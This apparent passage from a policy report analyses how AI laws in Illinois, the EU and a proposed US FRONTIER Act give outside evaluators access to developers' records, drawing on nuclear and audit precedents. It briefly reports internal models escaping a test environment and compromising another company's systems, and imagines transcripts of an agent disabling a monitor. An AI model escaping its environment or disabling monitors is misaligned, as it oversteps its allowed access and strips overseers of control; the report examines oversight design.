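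The access rule caused a dispute almost immediately, as the correspondence in Thompson's *Inspector Access to Facilities* (1980) shows. In October 1979 Wisconsin Electric told the NRC that it would hold an entrance meeting with inspectors and then provide an escort. Inspectors who came at night might have to wait for the escort to come in. The company worried about safety and who would pay if an inspector damaged something. Around the same time, another plant kept an inspector waiting for an hour and a half. The NRC's regional office intended to cite the plant, but first asked headquarters whether "unfettered" meant "unescorted".

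An NRC lawyer answered that access should depend on how a plant treated its own employees. If new employees needed training or an escort while learning the site, so did inspectors. Once inspectors had received a safety briefing, the plant had to let them in without an escort, and delaying them at the gate longer than employees was a violation. Visiting inspectors not stationed at the plant could still need an escort in radiation areas and other sensitive places. The lawyer conceded that companies might worry about controlling where these visitors went, and left that to be worked out case by case.

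The regional office wanted an answer within two weeks and waited about six months. But the answer was simple, because it depended mainly on facts that a plant could check at its own gate, and nobody had to decide how much access an inspection reasonably required.

Giving inspectors the same access as employees was not enough to protect surprise inspections, because an ordinary employee's arrival doesn't need to be kept secret. Some employees had been warning colleagues that an inspector was on site, so in 1988 the NRC proposed to ban such announcements. Silberg (1988), in *Licensee Announcements of Inspectors*, objected on behalf of a group of power companies. He accepted that inspectors should have the same access as employees but called the ban unworkable, arguing that a security guard who truthfully told the resident inspector that another inspector had arrived would be breaking the rule.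 He wanted the ban to cover only deliberate, plant-wide announcements. The NRC adopted the ban that October without this limit, although an inspector can ask a plant to announce a visit.

The access sentence was still essentially unchanged in February 2026, according to CustomsMobile, a website that republishes regulations. If a plant replaces its paper logs with a computer system that its operators use, the inspector can ask for the same access without waiting for an amendment.

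A right of access doesn't determine how much inspecting anyone does, and inspectors can have too little time to use it. In March 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2026) approved changes that it expects to cut routine inspection hours by 38%, though each operating plant will keep at least two resident inspectors. In September the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published a letter asking whether the NRC had properly assessed the combined effect of its reforms, including on independent oversight.

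The EU's AI regulation already mentions employee-level access, and Anthropic has given METR something similar. But "regular plant employee" is a fairly uniform category because many people at a nuclear plant need to move around it, whereas access can vary widely within an AI company. Only a few engineers may be able to access the weights of an unreleased model, while a salesperson may see little more than a customer does. A drafter would have to specify which employees' access an evaluator should match. One sensible choice is the staff who carry out the company's own risk assessments, since they do roughly the evaluator's job.

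Unlike a private evaluator, the NRC also licenses the plants and can order one to shut down, which presumably makes companies reluctant to keep its inspectors waiting at the gate. The NRC's argument about trade secrets relied on its inspectors being federal employees, so an AI law that used private evaluators would need its own confidentiality rules.

### Did the wording decide the outcome?

| Access right | Words that set its scope | Who interprets them | What a refusal can lead to |
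|---|---|---|---|
| Public platform data in the EU | "publicly accessible in their online interface" | The platform at first, then the European Commission | Fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover, after a long investigation |
| UK company audits | Books "at all times", and what the auditor "thinks necessary" | The auditor | A small criminal fine, an injunction, or disclosure in the audit report |
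| Routine nuclear safeguards | "only to the strategic points" | The country and the IAEA, by agreement | Referral to the IAEA's board and possibly the Security Council |
| US resident inspectors | "equivalent to access provided regular plant employees" | The NRC | A citation, a fine or action against the licence |

The strongest evidence that it matters who interprets a rule comes from cases where the interpretation changed but the wording did not. Article 40(12) of the DSA was the same in 2023, when platforms largely interpreted it for themselves, as in December 2025, when the Commission told X that its interpretation was wrong. The IAEA's model agreement also stayed the same in 1992, when the agency began treating undeclared material as its responsibility. In both cases an authority applied the existing text more broadly than before, but only after several years in the EU's case and a war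 in Iraq in the IAEA's.

When a law's wording plainly excluded something, the wording settled the matter. Access "only to the strategic points" could not be read as access to the whole site on a routine visit. British auditors had no statutory right to question ordinary employees until Parliament gave them one, and the NRC had to add a sentence to its rules to stop plants from announcing its inspectors' presence. An AI clause that covers "materials" but omits staff and systems could leave a similar gap, which is much easier to fix during drafting than afterwards.

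Choosing a law's wording can also mean choosing who decides what access is necessary. "As he thinks necessary" gives the decision to the auditor. "Reasonably necessary" on its own doesn't specify who decides, and in practice the decision often falls to whoever holds the documents. The NRC's formula replaces the judgement about need with a comparison that both sides can check.

The size of the penalty seems to have mattered less than how quickly and reliably it followed. The DSA allows very large fines, but X restricted researchers for years before it received one. A British company that stalls its auditor risks very little money, but it needs an audit report every year, and the auditor can disclose the stalling in that report. Iraq faced sanctions and military force and still obstructed inspectors, presumably because its government thought it had more to lose by cooperating.

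These cases don't fully show which features of a law make access work. The NRC has a clearly worded right of access, its own inspectors and power over a plant's licence, and any of these might explain its success. The British auditor is the most useful comparison for Illinois, because it too is a private firm that the company chooses and pays. Its legal right is stronger than the Illinois auditor's, yet Carillion still collapsed after audits in which the auditors hadn't pressed managers hard enough. Letting an AI auditor decide what is necessary would remove the developer's easiest excuse for refusing access, but the auditor would still have to be willing to ask for it.

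## Who decides when a developer and an evaluator disagree about access?

In the running case, an evaluator has 30 days before a model's release. It asks for raw reasoning traces and a version without safety training, but the developer offers only the access paying customers get. In the EU, the European Commission can decide the dispute before the 30 days begin. Under the FRONTIER Act, the evaluator could ask the Attorney General to take the developer to court. In Illinois, nobody has the power to decide in time. Most disputes will probably end before any official hears of them, so a lot also depends on what losses each side can withstand.

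### A refusal in Illinois

The Illinois Act gives a right of access only to the developer's compliance auditor, and it names no one to rule on a dispute while the audit is under way. The auditor can argue, accept less access, describe the problem in its report or resign. It can't sue under the Act, because the text published by the Illinois General Assembly creates no private right of action. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the Act's main civil penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

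Refusing access isn't a listed violation, so the Attorney General would have to rely on one that is. The closest is failing to have a third party perform an independent audit "as required by subsection (d)", the subsection that contains the access clause. The Attorney General could argue that an audit without the necessary materials is not the audit the law requires. The developer would reply that it hired an auditor who wrote a report, and that the legislature could have listed refusals if it had wanted to penalise them. The developer would probably win if the auditor signed a report with an ordinary conclusion, but the Attorney General would have a decent case if the auditor wrote that it couldn't reach a conclusion.

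The developer's own framework offers another route, because breaking it is a listed violation. If the developer promised in its framework to give outside testers raw reasoning traces before each release, refusing to provide them breaks that promise. But only developers that make specific promises risk a penalty this way, so company lawyers will presumably advise vague ones.

The Attorney General also has to find out about the refusal. Employees who manage the risk of critical safety incidents can report violations to the state, and the Act protects them from retaliation. It has no similar provision for auditors. It also lets developers impose confidentiality requirements and does not expressly exempt reports to the state. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted audit report either.

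An auditor could solve some of these problems by contract. Before starting work, it could ask the developer to agree on a list of materials and to name an arbitrator who would decide disputes within three working days. Nothing in the Act prevents this, and an auditor can sue over a broken contract even if it can't sue under the Act. But the developer can refuse and hire an auditor who doesn't ask for these terms.

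### A refusal in the EU

If the European Commission has appointed the evaluator as its expert, a developer that refuses access is refusing the Commission. The Commission's decision has already specified the traces, the model version and the deadline, so the standard of "appropriate" access has become a rule for this one evaluation. The developer can ask for more time before the deadline passes, and the Commission must then consider whether the developer's reasons are good enough and whether a delay would harm the investigation. The developer can also challenge the decision in the EU's courts, but it must comply in the meantime unless a court suspends the decision.

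Under Article 101 of the AI Act, a developer that fails to give the Commission access can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Imposing a fine takes time, because the Commission must first open proceedings, send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for an answer of up to 50 pages plus annexes. The developer can also see the documents behind the findings. But the Commission has five years to impose a fine, and each new request for access restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years in most cases.

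The Commission can act faster in an emergency. Even before it opens proceedings, it can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market. A developer planning to launch in three weeks would fear such an order far more than a fine in two years. The Commission needs only a provisional finding that the developer has broken the law, together with evidence of an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. However, the best evidence of that risk may be in the traces it hasn't seen.

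A developer might fairly object that the Commission decides what access it needs, conducts the evaluation and imposes the fine. Court review is the developer's main protection against an unreasonable demand. This arrangement favours the Commission about as much as the Illinois one favours the developer.

### A refusal under the FRONTIER Act

Under Section 5 of the FRONTIER Act, if a developer refused a licensed verifier's request, the verifier could refer the matter to the US Attorney General and to any state attorneys general who had signed up to receive referrals. The attorneys general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for each day the refusal lasted, and an injunction ordering the developer to comply. They could also seek daily penalties and injunctions on behalf of the ordinary compliance auditor, although the bill doesn't expressly provide for referrals from that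 auditor.

For a very large company, the injunction matters more than the fine. A developer with annual revenue of $10 billion takes in about $27 million a day, so the maximum penalty for a 30-day refusal would be little more than one day's revenue. The maximum first penalty in Illinois is less than an hour's revenue. In the EU, the same company could face a fine of about $300 million. Under the American bill, a refusal would have to last 300 days for the maximum penalty to reach that amount.

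A court would still have to decide what "reasonably necessary" means, and the 30 days before release would probably be over by then. The U.S. House of Representatives bill has a faster procedure for disputes over redactions. If an official thinks a developer has redacted too much of a published assessment report, the under secretary for AI security must review the redaction within 30 days and may read the full text in private. The bill offers no such review when the verifier can't see the evidence. Congress could extend the procedure to access disputes, but the under secretary would need to decide within days, since a 30-day review would take up the entire evaluation period in the running case.

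The under secretary could prevent many disputes through regulation. The bill requires regulations within 180 days of enactment that set minimum requirements for assessments. If these required every assessment to include a sample of raw reasoning traces, a developer could hardly argue that the traces weren't necessary. The under secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, for example to check a finding, and could demand the verifier's supporting materials. These powers wouldn't let the under secretary order a developer to hand over a particular file, but the prospect of a second assessment might discourage a developer from refusing a verifier's request.

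### What each side can threaten

The auditor in Illinois would normally want the developer to hire it again. The Act forbids the two from having a financial interest in each other and forbids payment that depends on the audit's results, but the developer still chooses the auditor every year. Insisting on the reasoning traces might make the audit much better, but it doesn't increase the auditor's fee, and it could lose the auditor the contract. As an invented example, suppose the contract brings in a profit of $500,000 a year and the auditor hopes to keep it for four more years. If insisting makes the developer 10 percentage points more likely to switch, it costs the auditor $200,000 on average.

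Small assessment firms have the most to lose in a dispute with a developer. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that many assessors are small enough to become financially dependent on the companies they assess. An accounting firm with thousands of clients could afford to lose one AI developer's business, unless it also sells that developer tax advice.

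Pressure can also narrow the scope of an evaluation before anyone refuses access. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes an evaluator that agrees to a narrow scope and issues a favourable report, which customers then mistake for approval of the whole system. Desai runs Schellman, a company that sells AI assurance, and has an interest in stricter rules on who may do the work. But the problem is real, because an auditor that has agreed not to look at internal use has no reason to ask for records of it. Desai also points out that the White House accord of 29 September 2026, in which developers promised independent assessments, doesn't define independence or specify how assessors should handle conflicts of interest.

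The launch date puts pressure on both sides, but usually more on the evaluator. If the developer takes three working days to answer each message, five exchanges use up 15 of the roughly 21 working days in the running case. The developer can prevail just by replying slowly, which is easy to excuse shortly before a launch. It has to hurry only if it needs something from the evaluator before the launch, such as a favourable statement to publish with the model. Neither Illinois nor the FRONTIER Act requires an audit to be finished before release.

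When an assessment is voluntary, the evaluator may also have to worry that the developer will withdraw. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) mentions exit clauses that would let a developer do so before the evaluator publishes its findings, as a way to manage reputational and legal risk. These clauses might persuade nervous companies to take part, but an evaluator that has spent two months on an assessment will think carefully before pressing for access if the developer can still cancel.

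The same paper describes a six-day investigation at OpenAI after internal models escaped a test environment and compromised systems at the AI company Hugging Face. The evaluators couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, but they asked for more complete transcripts to fill gaps in what they had. The evaluators were well known and the incident was already public, so OpenAI had good reasons to cooperate. A little-known firm conducting a routine audit would have less influence.

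A legislature can change these incentives without choosing the auditor. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier could lose its licence for departing from its approved plan in a way that seriously weakened its work. Suppose the plan requires the verifier to read raw traces, and accepting summaries instead carries a 5% chance of losing a licence worth $10 million. Giving in then costs $500,000 on average, more than the $200,000 it costs to insist. The verifier can also tell the developer that the plan leaves it no choice but to insist. The bill weakens another incentive by protecting licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes, so the risk of losing the licence has to be the main deterrent.

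A disclosure rule could also discourage developers from switching auditors. American listed companies must disclose when they change auditors and whether they had serious disagreements with the old one, including about the scope of the audit. The Illinois Act has no such requirement and does not expressly stop a developer from dismissing an auditor halfway through and hiring a more lenient one. A one-page public notice of each change and the reason for it would cost developers almost nothing.

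The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposes a more thorough solution, in which an independent body would provide accreditation and funding. If that body also assigned the auditors, an auditor wouldn't risk its next contract by asking for traces. The clearinghouse would still need a source of money, and developers might resist an auditor they hadn't chosen, especially one with access to their trade secrets. The EU already separates experts from developers by having the Commission choose the experts.

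### Access narrowed by security protocols

A developer can avoid openly refusing a request by agreeing to it with conditions. Suppose it gives the auditor 10,000 transcripts of its internal AI agents. For security, the auditor must read them at the developer's office, on two terminals available six hours a day, and can't copy them or use its own software. If each transcript takes five minutes, two people can read 1,440 in ten working days, or about 14% of the total. If three of the transcripts show an agent disabling a monitor and the auditors read at random, they have about a 63% chance of missing all three. With ordinary search software, they could scan all 10,000 transcripts in an afternoon.

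The Illinois Act permits all of these conditions because it doesn't require security protocols to be reasonable. The auditor's best argument would be that conditions this strict amount to withholding the transcripts, but the auditor has nobody to raise it with until the audit is over.

Under section 5(e) of the FRONTIER Act, a licensed verifier could object to each condition separately, because the section's protocols must be "narrowly tailored". American courts use this phrase mostly in constitutional cases, where it generally means that a restriction can't be much broader than its purpose requires. Keeping the transcripts on the premises would pass, since they may contain trade secrets. The ban on search software probably wouldn't, because the developer could install a search program on its own terminals without any transcript leaving the building. The six-hour limit would need a reason,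 such as a shortage of security staff. It is uncertain how a court would apply the phrase to a company's reading room, but the developer would at least have to explain its conditions.

Some other industries give outsiders deep access under tight security. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* cites the European Central Bank's inspections, in which the inspected bank must provide a lockable office and inspectors get read-only access to the relevant systems. In American patent cases, experts can read an opponent's source code on a secured computer at its lawyers' offices, but can't take copies away. Most of these restrictions limit what leaves the room, which interferes much less with an examiner's work than limiting what the examiner may read or run inside it.

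A federal court once ordered Capital One to produce a consultant's report on a data breach, so a developer might reasonably worry that an auditor's notes could end up in court too. Illinois exempts audit working papers held by the state from public records requests, but that doesn't protect them from disclosure in a lawsuit. A developer could therefore want to ban notes for legal reasons and describe the ban as a security measure. Having a lawyer review notes before they leave the premises, which the paper suggests, is less drastic, but it still lets the developer's side see what the auditor found interesting unless the lawyer is independent.

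The paper also suggests that developers monitor evaluators' activity to make sure they stay within the agreed scope. This could catch a careless or dishonest evaluator, but it could also reveal the tests to the developer in advance. An outside security firm could keep the activity logs and release them only after a suspected breach, which would deter theft without letting the developer follow the audit as it happens.

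### When the auditor reports what it couldn't see

Financial auditors have their own sanction when a client withholds something. They call the gap a scope limitation. If it is important but confined to one part of the accounts, the auditor gives a qualified opinion, approving the rest of the accounts. If the gap could affect the accounts as a whole, the auditor disclaims an opinion, declining to say whether they are right.

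Suppose a retailer has 20 warehouses and won't let the auditor inspect one of them. The auditor might give a qualified opinion, approving everything except the value of that warehouse's stock. If the retailer also withheld its bank records, the auditor would probably decline to give an opinion at all. If the company is listed in the United States, the securities regulator generally won't accept either result when it was caused by limits on what the auditor could examine. Lenders often insist on a clean opinion too. The retailer therefore needs a clean opinion more than it needs to keep its bank records private, so the auditor doesn't need the power to seize them.

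An AI auditor could write that a developer complied with its framework "except for internal monitoring, where we did not see the records". It is hard to say who would act on that exception under the Illinois Act. The law firm Akerman compares the Act to securities law because it requires disclosure and then leaves the public to judge ("buyer beware"). But investors in listed companies can sell their shares, and a regulator checks that the company's accounts carry a proper opinion. A casual chatbot user is unlikely to read the developer's compliance audit.

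Large business customers are more likely to act on an auditor's report. A bank choosing an AI supplier might refuse to buy from a developer whose auditor couldn't examine its security, and a government department could make a clean report a condition of its contracts. This pressure works only if some developer has a better report. If all five leading developers withhold reasoning traces and all five reports contain the same exception, the bank has no better-audited alternative among them.

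The sanction also works only if readers learn about the limitation. Illinois lets developers redact audit reports to protect cybersecurity, and an attacker might learn where to look from a sentence naming a monitoring system that the auditor couldn't inspect. The developer has to describe and justify the redaction, but only as far as its security concerns allow, so readers could learn little more than that the developer removed a paragraph for security reasons.

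The FRONTIER Act doesn't rely on customers in the same way. A licensed verifier must send its report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time, and its lead partner must certify that the report omits nothing material. The under secretary, who can order another assessment, would therefore learn of the limitation even if no customer did. This could work without market demand for clean reports, provided the under secretary reads the reports and acts on them. Verifiers may also protect themselves by listing every small inconvenience, making serious refusals harder to notice. The bill does little to prevent this. One clause requires verifiers to report only "material" limitations, but another requires them to report any limitation on their ability to assess the developer's framework thoroughly.

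Illinois could get some of the same effect by providing that a disclaimer counts as a failure to have an audit. The developer would then face a penalty whenever its refusals left the auditor unable to reach a conclusion. Auditors might become more reluctant to disclaim if doing so led to a fine for their client, but the Attorney General would no longer have to rely on a doubtful reading of the Act.

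### Auditing standards without a profession

Scope limitations work in finance partly because auditors agree on when a gap in the evidence is serious. The Illinois Act requires "generally accepted auditing standards", which in American financial auditing are written rules on independence, planning and evidence. These rules require an auditor to have "sufficient appropriate" evidence before giving an opinion. An AI auditor could cite that principle when asking for raw records, but no accepted standard specifies how many reasoning traces are sufficient or whether a summary is appropriate evidence of what a model did.

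*Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026), from the trade association NetChoice, argues that companies can't comply with standards that don't exist or hire auditors for work that has no defined method. NetChoice asked legislators to remove the audit, or at least to study first whether anyone could perform it. NetChoice is right that there is no settled method for auditing frontier AI safety, but the objection is less convincing for much of what Illinois requires. Accountants already know how to check whether an organisation followed its own written procedures. They would need no new science to find out whether a promised safety review took place before a release, though judging whether the review was technically sound is harder.

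The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights answers that the audit duty starts only in 2028, which gives auditors time to develop their methods. It also reports that New York removed a similar requirement from its own AI law after months of negotiation in which the industry had a lot of influence. Few firms will train AI auditors if nobody has to hire them, so waiting for a profession to form might mean waiting indefinitely.

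In The Korea Times' *Illinois ordered an audit of AI developers. Who will do it?* (2026), two founders of an AI assurance company point out that Illinois provides no licence, registry or disciplinary board for its auditors. They say that accounting firms know how to audit an organisation but have yet to build AI expertise into their methods, and that specialist evaluation labs have the expertise but don't do compliance audits. Many of these labs, they add, also have research relationships with developers. They read the Act as forbidding these relationships, which seems too strict. The Act bans a "financial interest" in the other party but expressly allows payment for services, so a lab that once tested a developer's model for a fee could probably still qualify.

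Access disputes are harder for auditors to win because AI auditing has no established profession. Suppose a written standard barred auditors from giving an opinion on a monitoring system without sampling its raw records, and a board could discipline auditors who broke the rule. Every qualified firm would then refuse to give an opinion to a developer that withheld the records, so the developer would gain nothing by switching firms. Without such a standard, an auditor that asks for the records is only expressing its own view of what an audit requires, and the developer can look for another auditor that doesn't insist on them.

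Several groups are trying to fill the gap. Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels, which would make clear what readers must assume to trust a given audit. Desai describes a joint offering from the American accountants' institute and the AI standards company AIUC. It combines an established check of a company's controls with technical tests of its AI agents, repeated every quarter. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws in September 2026, one on standards for independent verification organisations and one creating a registry of evaluators, according to Johnson's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). A California Assembly analysis describes a commission that would write standards for AI auditors. The Attorney General and the president of the state accountancy board, or their representatives, would have seats on it.

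The outcome of these disputes will depend partly on who writes the standards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that developers may engage assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". Developers know their systems best, and testing everything in equal depth would be wasteful. But if the Forum's wording became the accepted standard, a developer that refused an auditor's request could cite its own judgement about what was useful as proof that it had followed good practice.

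### Critics and defenders of the current designs

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) worries most about laws with no outside check. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) warns that without robust third-party verification, officials may enforce California's law only in fairly egregious cases. An audit could help officials notice less obvious violations, but only if the auditor can see the relevant records. In Illinois, if a developer successfully withheld those records, the Attorney General could know little more than under California's law.

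The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that bad audits may "do more to protect AI companies than people". Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. An audit that excludes the main risk can be worse than none if customers and officials take it as proof of safety. Better procedures for settling access disputes wouldn't fix this problem, because an auditor with a narrow job has little reason to ask for more access.

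*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report co-written by two GovAI researchers, defends a more gradual approach. California's law lets companies design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, and gives the government the power to check. The report calls this a critical first step and says that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating AI. This is a reasonable defence of starting with flexible duties, but access disputes that end privately give legislators little evidence for the next step. A gradual approach therefore needs an official record of what auditors requested and received.

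A fair referee would also be of limited use without records. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the FRONTIER Act a meaningful step forward but argues that oversight begins too late unless records are made as events happen. In the running case, an official could order the developer to hand over its reasoning traces on the first morning of the evaluation, but if the developer deletes traces after seven days, the evaluator will get only the last week of them.

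## Can one clause combine a fixed list with an open duty?

A law can list the artifacts an evaluator always gets and also require the developer to provide whatever else the evaluation needs. The EU regulation and the American clauses already mix the two to some extent, but none guarantees an evaluator much. How well a mixture works depends on easily overlooked details. For instance, a list can narrow the general duty next to it, and a presumption in the evaluator's favour does little good if nobody can enforce it before the evaluation ends.

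### Lists that end in a general phrase

Many laws name a few things and then add a phrase such as "and the like". In *Catalogs*, Parchomovsky and Stein (2016) argue that this form, which they call a catalog, often works better than either a rule or a standard. A catalog has at least two named items and a general provision that lets courts add others of the same kind. One of their examples is a ban on leaving a dog, a cat "or another pet" unattended in a parked car. A court can't excuse someone who left a dog there, however good the reason. It may extend the ban to a hamster but not to an adopted alligator, even if the alligator would suffer just as much, because the named animals limit the category to ordinary household companions.

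When a clause names specific items and ends with a general phrase, the named items work like a rule from the first day, and each court decision that adds an item gives later courts more guidance. An access clause could do this by naming reasoning traces, incident logs "and other materials". The evaluator would get the traces and logs without having to argue for them, and the general phrase could cover artifacts that nobody had thought of.

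Courts may read the general phrase too narrowly. Under the canon of *ejusdem generis* ("of the same kind"), general words that follow a list cover only things similar to those on it. A District of Columbia law on dangerous weapons named firearms, knives, razors and metal knuckles, among others. In *Edwards v. United States* (1990), the court held that a man who had hit his wife's head against a toilet bowl hadn't used a dangerous weapon, because none of the listed weapons was a fixed object. The court accepted that the bowl could injure her just as badly as a loose object. Hawaii's supreme court reasoned similarly in *State v. Kahalewai* (1975), holding that a ban on supplying minors with intoxicants such as acetone didn't cover alcohol or tobacco, because the named substances were all industrial solvents.

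Parchomovsky and Stein approve of both decisions because the canon stops courts from using a general phrase to make policy. But the canon could seriously limit an evaluator's access. If a clause covers "reasoning traces, incident logs and other materials", a developer can argue that both named items are stored records, so "other materials" does not include interviews with staff or the chance to fine-tune a model.

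A list can also help a clause cover new technology. A federal ban on possessing child pornography listed books, magazines, films and video tapes "or other matter". In *United States v. Lacy* (1997), an appeals court held that computer disks and drives counted because, like the listed items, they could contain images. A drafter can encourage this reading by naming items that differ in form but share a purpose. For example, a clause could name a log, a running model and an interview, which have little in common except that an evaluator can learn from them.

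Drafters often add "including but not limited to" to keep a list from narrowing the general words, but American courts have disagreed about whether this works. In *Cooper Distributing v. Amana Refrigeration* (1995), a federal appeals court held that the phrase made the narrowing canon inapplicable. In *Shelby County State Bank v. Van Diest Supply* (2002), another considered a lien on all of a company's inventory, "including but not limited to" goods from a particular supplier. It read the lien as covering only that supplier's goods, because a lender claiming all the inventory would have little reason to describe part of it in such detail. Both cases concerned contracts, and a court might treat a statute differently. It's safer to put the general duty in a separate sentence, state its purpose, and add that the list doesn't limit the duty.

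The European Commission regulation uses the phrase for employee-level access. The canon is less likely to narrow the clause there, because EU courts rely heavily on a law's purpose and the regulation ties access to "the objectives of the evaluation". The risk is greater in Illinois, where the clause names only published documents. A developer could argue that "materials" means documents of roughly that kind. The auditor could reply that one type of document is not enough to define a category.

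### Presuming that the evaluator needs what it asks for

Even if a court reads the general duty broadly, the developer and the evaluator can still disagree about a particular request. The drafter can decide in advance which of them has the burden of proof. For example, the drafter could include a presumption that the evaluation needs whatever the evaluator requests, unless the developer shows otherwise.

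Suppose an official considers disputed requests for ten items. The evaluator clearly needs four of them and clearly doesn't need two, and the official can't tell about the other four. The evaluator gets four items if it has to prove its need, and eight if the developer has to disprove it. A presumption in the evaluator's favor therefore doubles what it receives, even though the official's opinion of each request stays the same.

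A good theoretical argument supports putting this burden on the developer. In 1989 the law professor Ian Ayres and the economist Robert Gertner argued that courts should sometimes fill a gap in a contract with a "penalty default", a term that the better-informed party dislikes. That party then has a reason to speak up and negotiate a different one. The standard illustration is the 1854 English case *Hadley v. Baxendale*, in which a carrier was late delivering a mill's broken crankshaft and the mill stood idle. The court held that the carrier didn't owe the mill its lost profits, because it couldn't have foreseen them. A miller who knows this rule has a reason to warn the carrier that the mill can't run without the shaft, and the carrier can then take more care or charge more.

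In a dispute over access, the developer knows better than the evaluator which records exist, how sensitive they are and whether something less sensitive would do. Under a "reasonably necessary" standard, it can refuse in one sentence, and the evaluator then has to explain why it needs a file it has never seen. Under the presumption, the developer has to hand the file over unless it gives a reason. It might say, for example, that the transcripts contain customers' personal data and offer a copy with names removed. The evaluator learns something useful from such an answer even if the developer wins.

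A penalty default doesn't always lead people to disclose information. If there is only one carrier in town, the miller may hide how much he depends on the shaft for fear of a higher price. Likewise, a developer may avoid explaining why a file is sensitive because the explanation would show the evaluator where to look. Because the presumption applies only to what the evaluator requests, the developer also has a reason not to mention that a record exists. A duty to supply an index of relevant records and internal tools, much like the data catalogues that EU platforms must publish, would help.

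Parties to a contract can normally agree to drop a default term. Developers would probably ask auditors to give up the presumption before hiring them, so the law should make any such agreement void.

Evaluators could abuse the presumption too. An evaluator that requested 500 items on the first day would force the developer to defend 500 refusals, and the developer would probably miss some. Requiring a sentence on the purpose of each request would discourage the most careless ones. Drafters should also exclude copies of the model's weights from the presumption, though it could still cover running and fine-tuning the model on the developer's hardware.

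### Lists that a regulator updates

A presumption deals with new artifacts one request at a time. A legislature can instead let an agency add them to the list for everyone. The US Clean Air Act works partly like this. It names nearly 200 hazardous pollutants, and Parchomovsky and Stein point out that some of its entries also cover any substance containing the named chemical. A chemist can tell whether those entries cover a new compound without anyone weighing its costs and benefits.

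An access list could borrow this technique by covering "any record that replaces, contains or is derived from a listed record". A developer then couldn't escape the duty by renaming its incident log or storing reasoning traces in a new format. The agency would still have to add any entirely new kind of artifact to the list.

Agencies don't always use such powers. Congress wrote the current pollutant list in 1990, and the Environmental Protection Agency did not add a chemical to it until January 2022. An AI access list left unchanged for even three years would be badly out of date. A fixed schedule helps only if something happens when the agency misses it. For example, if the agency issued no new list by 1 March, the law could let evaluators use every tool and record that the developer's own risk-assessment staff used in the previous year. Developers would then have a reason to want the agency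 to finish on time.

Each regular update also gives lobbyists a chance to shorten the list. A partial remedy is to let additions take effect within weeks but require a year's notice for removals.

### Access levels tied to risk

A law could also give evaluators more access to more dangerous models. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, AL1 to AL3, each of which includes everything in the one before.

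| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | Time | Where it might fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, training checkpoints, raw reasoning traces, versions without safety training, safety filters on or off | System prompt, outline of the training data, statements about internal tests, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and new models with low systemic risk |
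| AL2 | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, word probabilities, control over sampling, responses of the safety filters | Detailed test methods, settings and tools used in the released product | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | Full access to activations, gradients and safety filters, fine-tuning with the evaluator's own training objective | Full internal test reports and transcripts, detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days | Very large jumps in capability, or releases that depend on the results |

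In the running case, the evaluator would get both the reasoning traces and the version without safety training even at AL1, the lowest level. Charnock and colleagues infer this partly from the EU's code of practice, which calls for access to reasoning traces and the least restricted versions when outsiders monitor a model after release. The security risks of giving the same access before release are probably similar. Charnock and colleagues also think companies could already provide AL2 safely, although in January 2026 they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model.

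The main problem with tying access to risk is that someone has to choose the access level before the tests that would reveal the risk. A developer that calls a release a minor update would have to provide only AL1. If the evaluator then finds nothing because it couldn't fine-tune the model, it has no evidence to support a demand for AL2. Nuclear inspectors had the same difficulty in Iraq. A law could avoid this by starting every new model at AL2 and letting the developer argue for less access.

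The levels are also meant for tests of dangerous capabilities. None includes incident logs, which a compliance auditor would probably want first. Because Charnock and colleagues expect to revise the levels as practice changes, a law that copied them would need regular updates, like any other list.

### Principles first, rules later

A legislature could begin with broad duties and make them more specific later, instead of combining a list and an open duty from the start. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends this for most regulation of frontier AI. At first, the law might, for example, require developers to keep risks to an acceptable level and let them work out how. Regulators and outside evaluators would watch them closely, and the duties would become more like rules as good practice emerged.

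Their reasons are persuasive for safety measures. The risks are changing quickly, the methods are immature, and developers know more than officials do. If an official prescribed a detailed test for dangerous capabilities, it might soon be useless, partly because the best way to bring out a hidden ability can differ between models.

But Schuett and colleagues treat access to information differently. They think the duty to report information, one of the nine safety practices they examine, should "likely be quite specific", because governments already have a fairly clear idea of what to ask for and companies have reasons to withhold information. They also suggest that the law could be more specific about access for outside researchers and evaluators than about which research developers should do. Regulators need this access to enforce broad safety duties, since they can't tell whether a company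 is following a vague principle without seeing what it does. The proposal therefore gives little support to a clause that makes access itself vague.

American lawmakers have followed about half of this advice. California and Illinois let developers design their own safety frameworks, as a principles-first approach suggests, and are fairly specific about what to publish. But Illinois left the terms of the auditor's access almost entirely open. The EU has come closer to the recommended sequence, because the European Commission regulation made the AI Act's access clause more specific two years after the Act, though only by adding examples.

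Illinois has not scheduled a second step of this kind, so developers may settle the meaning of "reasonably necessary" through their own practice before it does. A legislature that wants to start with a broad duty can schedule the later change in the same law. For example, "reasonably necessary" could stand alone until 1 January 2029, when an agency's list would become the minimum. If the agency hadn't written one by then, a short list in the law would take effect.

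### How the EU text changed

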